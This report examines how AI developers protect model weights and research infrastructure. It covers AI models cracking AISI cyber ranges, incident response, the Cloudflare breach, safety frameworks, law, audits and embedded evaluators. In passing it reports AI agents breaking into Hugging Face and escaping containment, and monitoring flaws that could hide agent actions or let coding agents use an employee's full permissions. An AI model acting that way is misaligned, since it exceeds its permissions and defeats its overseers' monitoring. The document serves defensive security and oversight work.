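Boundaries also give defenders more chances to notice an intruder, even one who crosses them quickly. If each crossing has a 30% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, an intruder will cross four boundaries unnoticed only 24% of the time.

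Real response times can be long. At Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, intruders linked to China broke into the zone that holds its internet-facing applications. Staff noticed within 24 hours and disconnected the whole zone from the internet after about 36 hours, according to FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026). An intruder who needs 6 hours to cross each boundary could cross six in that time. The laboratory's monitoring tools had flagged the problem but couldn't act on it, because users had complained that the tools slowed things down.

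### How fast AI models get through

AISI's tests of AI models suggest that the time attackers need to cross a network is falling. Taking over The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The network has known weaknesses and no active defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10.

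Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps and did not deliberately add a way in. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, single sign-on and a dedicated workstation for administrators, so it includes several of the defences recommended for AI developers. The models had to gain administrator control of the research section.

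| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, the network would have passed.

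A security team that needed 24 hours to respond would have stopped the median GPT-6 Astra run but not the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. To stop the fastest run, it would have needed to respond within about five hours. The water utility's 20-minute response would have stopped any of the runs, as long as the staff noticed the model.

The test conditions helped the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that one important Windows protection was off, and that nobody was watching for intruders. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. The router error also let the models skip the outer machines, so the times don't measure how long it takes to cross one boundary. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to strengthen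 the isolation between sections and to test starting points both outside and inside the network.

Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More money or a human helper might have made the models faster still. Irregular, a security company that tests models against real software and hardware, found clearer limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither solved any in the top category.

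The cost may matter as much as the speed. The median run cost $168, far below the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur attacker at SL1, the lowest security level. For now, an amateur would have to get past the safeguards and monitoring on OpenAI's models. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models with comparable capabilities to be openly downloadable during 2027, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

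According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also cautioned that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Detection is the defence that Zero Energy did not test, and it helps only if defenders respond quickly.

### The order of response

When an alarm turns out to be real, the order of the containment steps matters because a step taken too early may have to be repeated.

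1. **Isolate** the affected machines and accounts, so that the intruder can't go further.
2. **Revoke sessions and tokens.** A new password doesn't end a login that is already open.
3. **Replace signing keys** if the intruder could have reached them. Otherwise the intruder can issue new tokens as fast as the staff revoke the old ones.
4. **Rotate credentials**, which means replacing every password and key the intruder may have seen. Staff should do this from a clean machine, because an intruder who still controls the old one can read the replacements.
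5. **Rebuild** the affected machines from copies known to be good.
6. **Check for access left behind**, such as new accounts, extra permissions or connected applications. If anything turns up, start again at the first step.

The second step, revoking stolen tokens, is easy to neglect. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that neither of the organisations CISA tested in 2026 had a process for it. A developer should practise the third step, replacing the signing key, too, since a new key can log everybody out and stop jobs that rely on the old one.

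The last two steps are necessary because intruders prepare for discovery. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how defenders in the 2024 test removed most of the team's access over several weeks, but the team kept access to four machines. The team had also used a different method to keep its access to each of the first four servers it secured, so that finding one wouldn't reveal the others. At the water utility, the team found a disabled account that still owned an application with access to everyone's email, and switched the account back on. Deleting the account and removing the application's permissions would have prevented this.

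Someone on duty must be allowed to isolate a zone without first getting a senior manager's approval, and should use that power sooner than OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. Small zones make this decision easier because a false alarm interrupts one cluster instead of the whole company. If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping it loses at most an hour of computing plus the time it is paused.

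### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Okta's breach in autumn 2023 exposed Cloudflare credentials. In October, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a prompt response had contained the attack. Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of exposed credentials but missed one token and three machine accounts because staff wrongly believed nobody used them.

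| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November, 09:22 | An intruder starts trying the credentials |
| 15 November, 16:28 | The intruder gets into the internal wiki and bug tracker |
| 16 November, 14:36 | The intruder creates an account that looks like an employee's |
| 22 November, 14:18 | The intruder installs a tool for lasting access to the server, and later reaches the source code |
| 23 November, 16:00 | An alarm follows a change to an administrator group |
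| 23 November, 16:35 | Cloudflare disables the machine account behind that change |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last sign of the intruder |

The intruder had been inside Cloudflare's systems for eight days before the alarm went off. The alarm came two minutes after the change that triggered it, and staff removed the first account 35 minutes later. Detection took about ten times as long as the whole response, so Cloudflare had much more to gain from detecting the intruder earlier than from responding faster. The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and a decoy there might have raised an alarm a week earlier.

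The other boundaries mostly held, although at 6 hours per boundary the intruder had time to cross 35. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the intruder failed to enter the build, release and monitoring systems, and never reached the global network, customer databases or AI models. They credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys. One of the four credentials opened a cloud environment, but that environment had no connection to the global network or customer data. The intruder's attempts to enter a data centre in São Paulo that wasn't yet in use also failed, even though Cloudflare hadn't enforced one of the access rules there.

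Cloudflare sells tools of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation. The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found nothing Cloudflare had missed.

Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and wiped and reinstalled every machine in its global network. It physically separated its test systems and replaced the equipment in São Paulo, although the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it. The work occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January. Trying each old credential after the October replacement would have taken far less work and would have shown that four still worked. Staff could also have deleted the credentials they thought were unused, since deleting one that really is unused disrupts nothing.

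The boundaries did less to protect the source code. The intruder viewed 120 of 11,904 repositories and packed 76 of them for download, and Cloudflare treated all 76 as stolen. Cloudflare worried mainly about credentials and vulnerabilities in the code, because it doesn't consider the code itself especially valuable. At an AI developer, 76 well-chosen repositories could contain most of the methods worth stealing, and replacing credentials wouldn't undo that loss.

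## What outsiders can ask for and check

Investors, regulators and the public can't attack an AI developer's systems to see how far they would get, so they have to rely on the company's promises, legally required disclosures, and what independent evaluators publish. Most of that information is about how models behave, with very little about who can access the systems behind them.

### What the developers promise

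Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 weighted criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 10% for a bare mention and 25% for partial detail, with higher scores of 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

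The study scored companies on their descriptions of containment, its term for security against the theft or escape of a model. Amazon scored highest, with 74%, because it gave nearly three pages of details, such as its encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI 0%.

Companies that set clear security targets didn't always describe clear measures for meeting them. Meta scored 75% for stating how secure a model should be at each level of danger, while OpenAI scored 10%. No company scored above 50% for showing that its measures meet its targets, and only Anthropic and OpenAI, at 25% each, described any substantive outside verification.

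These scores measure what companies have written down, not how secure they are. A company can score badly despite strong security because its policy is short, or score well without following what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual accompanying report, although the company's framework promised to share evaluation results.

The scores are also becoming outdated. A later revision of the study notes that Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, but the company's 40% score is still for the May 2025 version. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry and can't promise to do alone.

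Anthropic's recommendations and its own plan differ greatly for the stage when AI can do the work of the company's own researchers. It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, and enough internal restriction or monitoring that even the chief executive couldn't get significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for intruders and suspicious insiders. Logs can help catch an intruder sooner, but they don't reduce what a compromised account can reach.

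GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing its published safety goals at this stage, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic describes the goals themselves as public targets, not hard commitments.

In the same policy, Anthropic also promises to keep in place any protection described in its risk reports or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. This promise may be more useful to outsiders. The company plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but reviewers could confirm that a risk report came out on time without testing a firewall.

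Independent checks of internal systems have begun, but they mostly concern AI agents. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, and gave the company a 26-page report and outsiders a shorter account.

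METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's equivalent system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the monitoring, as well as a possible way for coding agents to use all of an employee's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

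| Developer | Stated aim | Controls it describes | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintain or improve its current protections; log all critical AI development | Two-person access to weights, limits on outgoing data and others | Monitoring of agents; parts of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | No clear security target | Detailed for models of "High" capability, not for the "Critical" level above | Monitoring of agents |
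| Google DeepMind | A RAND security level for each dangerous capability | Tests of its security measures, without proof that they suffice | Risk from internal agents |
| Meta | Only a few experts may use the most dangerous models | Very little | Risk from internal agents |
| xAI | "Appropriate" security standards | None in detail | No known check of internal access |

The rows for the last four companies are based on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, and the companies may promise more in newer versions. None of the published checks shows whether an intruder on a researcher's laptop could reach the weights.

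System cards, the reports that accompany new models, rarely help with that question because they mostly cover what a model can do, though some describe when internal access begins. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a 24-hour review before the company deployed the model internally.

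### What the law requires

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, so outsiders also need duties it can't drop. Three sets of rules cover part of the problem.

| Rules | Systems covered | Intruders covered | Who sees the evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights; risks from internal use of frontier models | Insiders, outsiders and models that evade oversight | The public, with redactions; a state office gets summaries of internal risks | In force since 1 January 2026 |
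| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same | Largely the same | The public, with redactions, and the state | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Models with "systemic risk", especially their unreleased weights | Insiders, non-state outsiders, models that copy themselves, and others the developer expects | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and powers to fine a year later |

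SB 53's main duties apply to large developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models. The company must also send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

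But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for the plan itself. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own promises rewards vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" security than a promise to let no more than 20 people read its weights.

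The EU's rules go further. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice. Its security measures include a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, regular audits of who may access them, and background checks on people who could. Signatories must describe their security measures to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

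The rules also differ on when a developer must report a theft. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would probably not have to report that a foreign government had quietly copied its model. Under the EU code, it would have to report a serious breach of that kind within five days.

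None of the three clearly covers algorithmic secrets. A developer could protect its weights well, leave its training methods open to every employee, and still comply.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal evidence that no report contains, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

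### What an audit of the public product misses

An auditor who sends 10,000 dangerous requests to a developer's public chatbot and sees it refuse them all has learned something useful about the chatbot but nothing about the research cluster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included unreleased models, and they escaped through a package service that no customer uses. Every step of that break-in could have happened even if the public product had refused every dangerous request.

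The models a company uses internally often differ from the ones it sells. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. An audit that starts on release day does not cover earlier internal use or versions that are never released.

Ordinary security certificates can also leave out research infrastructure. For SOC 2, a common one, the company describes the system the auditor will examine, which is often the service it sells. An outsider should therefore read this description before the auditor's conclusion, and ask whether it includes the training clusters, the identity provider and the machines their administrators use.

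Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including internal use of models and information security. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge a single system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and the top two aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. No auditor today can therefore prove to an outsider that nobody at a company has kept a secret copy of the weights.

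Even a broad audit can go out of date in days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, an auditor could certify that a cluster has no route to the internet, on the condition that nobody adds a shared service. Without such a condition, a yearly certificate for OpenAI's rebuilt package service would have been worthless within about a day.

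### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outsiders deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR now have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

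Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR doesn't need approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

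OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

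None of these four tasks is infrastructure security. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, puts the initial focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture also omits infrastructure security. It covers testing models, their alignment and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR's role at Anthropic is the broadest, because METR may report on risks, incidents and safety practices in general. METR could look into who can read the weights, but Anthropic hasn't announced that METR will do so.

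The evaluators at OpenAI also have less freedom. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

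Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI because none of the evaluators can read its internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Her criticism is especially strong for security. An evaluator who read the right chat channels might have connected the separate warnings that OpenAI's staff had about the agents' message board. But chat also contains many of a developer's research methods, so OpenAI has reason to hesitate to share it. It could give one or two evaluators access to the channels about incidents and infrastructure but not those about model design.

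Giving evaluators accounts adds some risk of a break-in. If each account has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the invented figure used earlier, six accounts with broad access add about a 3% yearly chance that at least one is compromised. That is small compared with the risk from the thousands of accounts a developer already has, provided the evaluators follow rules at least as strict as the staff's. In the summer test at OpenAI, the two visiting researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

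Another weakness is that an evaluator that depends on one developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Outsiders can ask all five who will examine their infrastructure and who will pay for the examination.

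### Disclosure that doesn't help attackers

Developers have a fair argument against answering every question in public. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people who can read the weights to choose whom to bribe, and attackers could exploit an unrepaired path from a laptop to the weight enclave if it were disclosed. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, and note that companies rarely publish penetration test results for the same reason.

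Keeping the design of its access zones secret gives a developer only limited protection, because former employees, suppliers and job advertisements will reveal much of it anyway. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and a developer should design its zones to the same standard. Secrecy is most useful for weaknesses that the company hasn't yet repaired.

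Too much secrecy also removes the pressure to improve. When Anthropic blacked out the caveats in its August risk report, it could still have published the number of serious gaps and the date by which it expected to close them. That would have helped the public much more than an attacker.

A company can usually publish counts, dates and whether a system met a stated limit, and give names, locations and open weaknesses only to an auditor or regulator. If it published the exact time needed to revoke all sessions, an intruder would know how long a stolen token stays useful. Publishing "under one hour, tested in October" reveals much less and still lets outsiders hold the company to a standard.

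Confidential reports need protection as well. If one government office keeps the security annexes of every leading developer on its ordinary network, an intruder there can learn how all of those developers protect their systems. Inspectors could instead read the most sensitive parts at each company and take away only their conclusions.

A count of official permissions leaves out the accounts that can reach the weights indirectly, so the definitions matter as much as the numbers. The figures below need to come from an attack graph and from tests, and an independent person should check how the company obtained them.

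| Evidence to ask for | What a useful answer includes | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of identities that can read protected weights | People and machine accounts, including those that could get there indirectly or request temporary access | Public: a range. Auditor: the full list |
| Effect of losing the company login | Whether someone who controls the main identity provider could reach the weights or approve access to them | Public: yes or no. Auditor: the design |
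| Last boundary test | Date, who ran it, where they started, how far they got, and what has changed since | Public: date, tester and whether they reached the target. Auditor: the path |
| Time needed to revoke all sessions and tokens | A measured time from an exercise, including machine accounts and AI agents | Public: whether it met a stated limit. Auditor: the exact time |
| Time needed to copy the weights out | All exits running at once, with compressed weights | Auditor and regulator |
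| Services that connect zones | Which ones high-risk evaluations can reach, and what credentials those services hold | Auditor and regulator |
| Access to algorithmic secrets | How many people and agents can read the most valuable methods, and how often their access expires | Public: a range. Auditor: the projects |
| Unrepaired serious findings | Number, age and planned repair date, confirmed by someone who didn't do the repair | Public: number and age. Auditor: the details |
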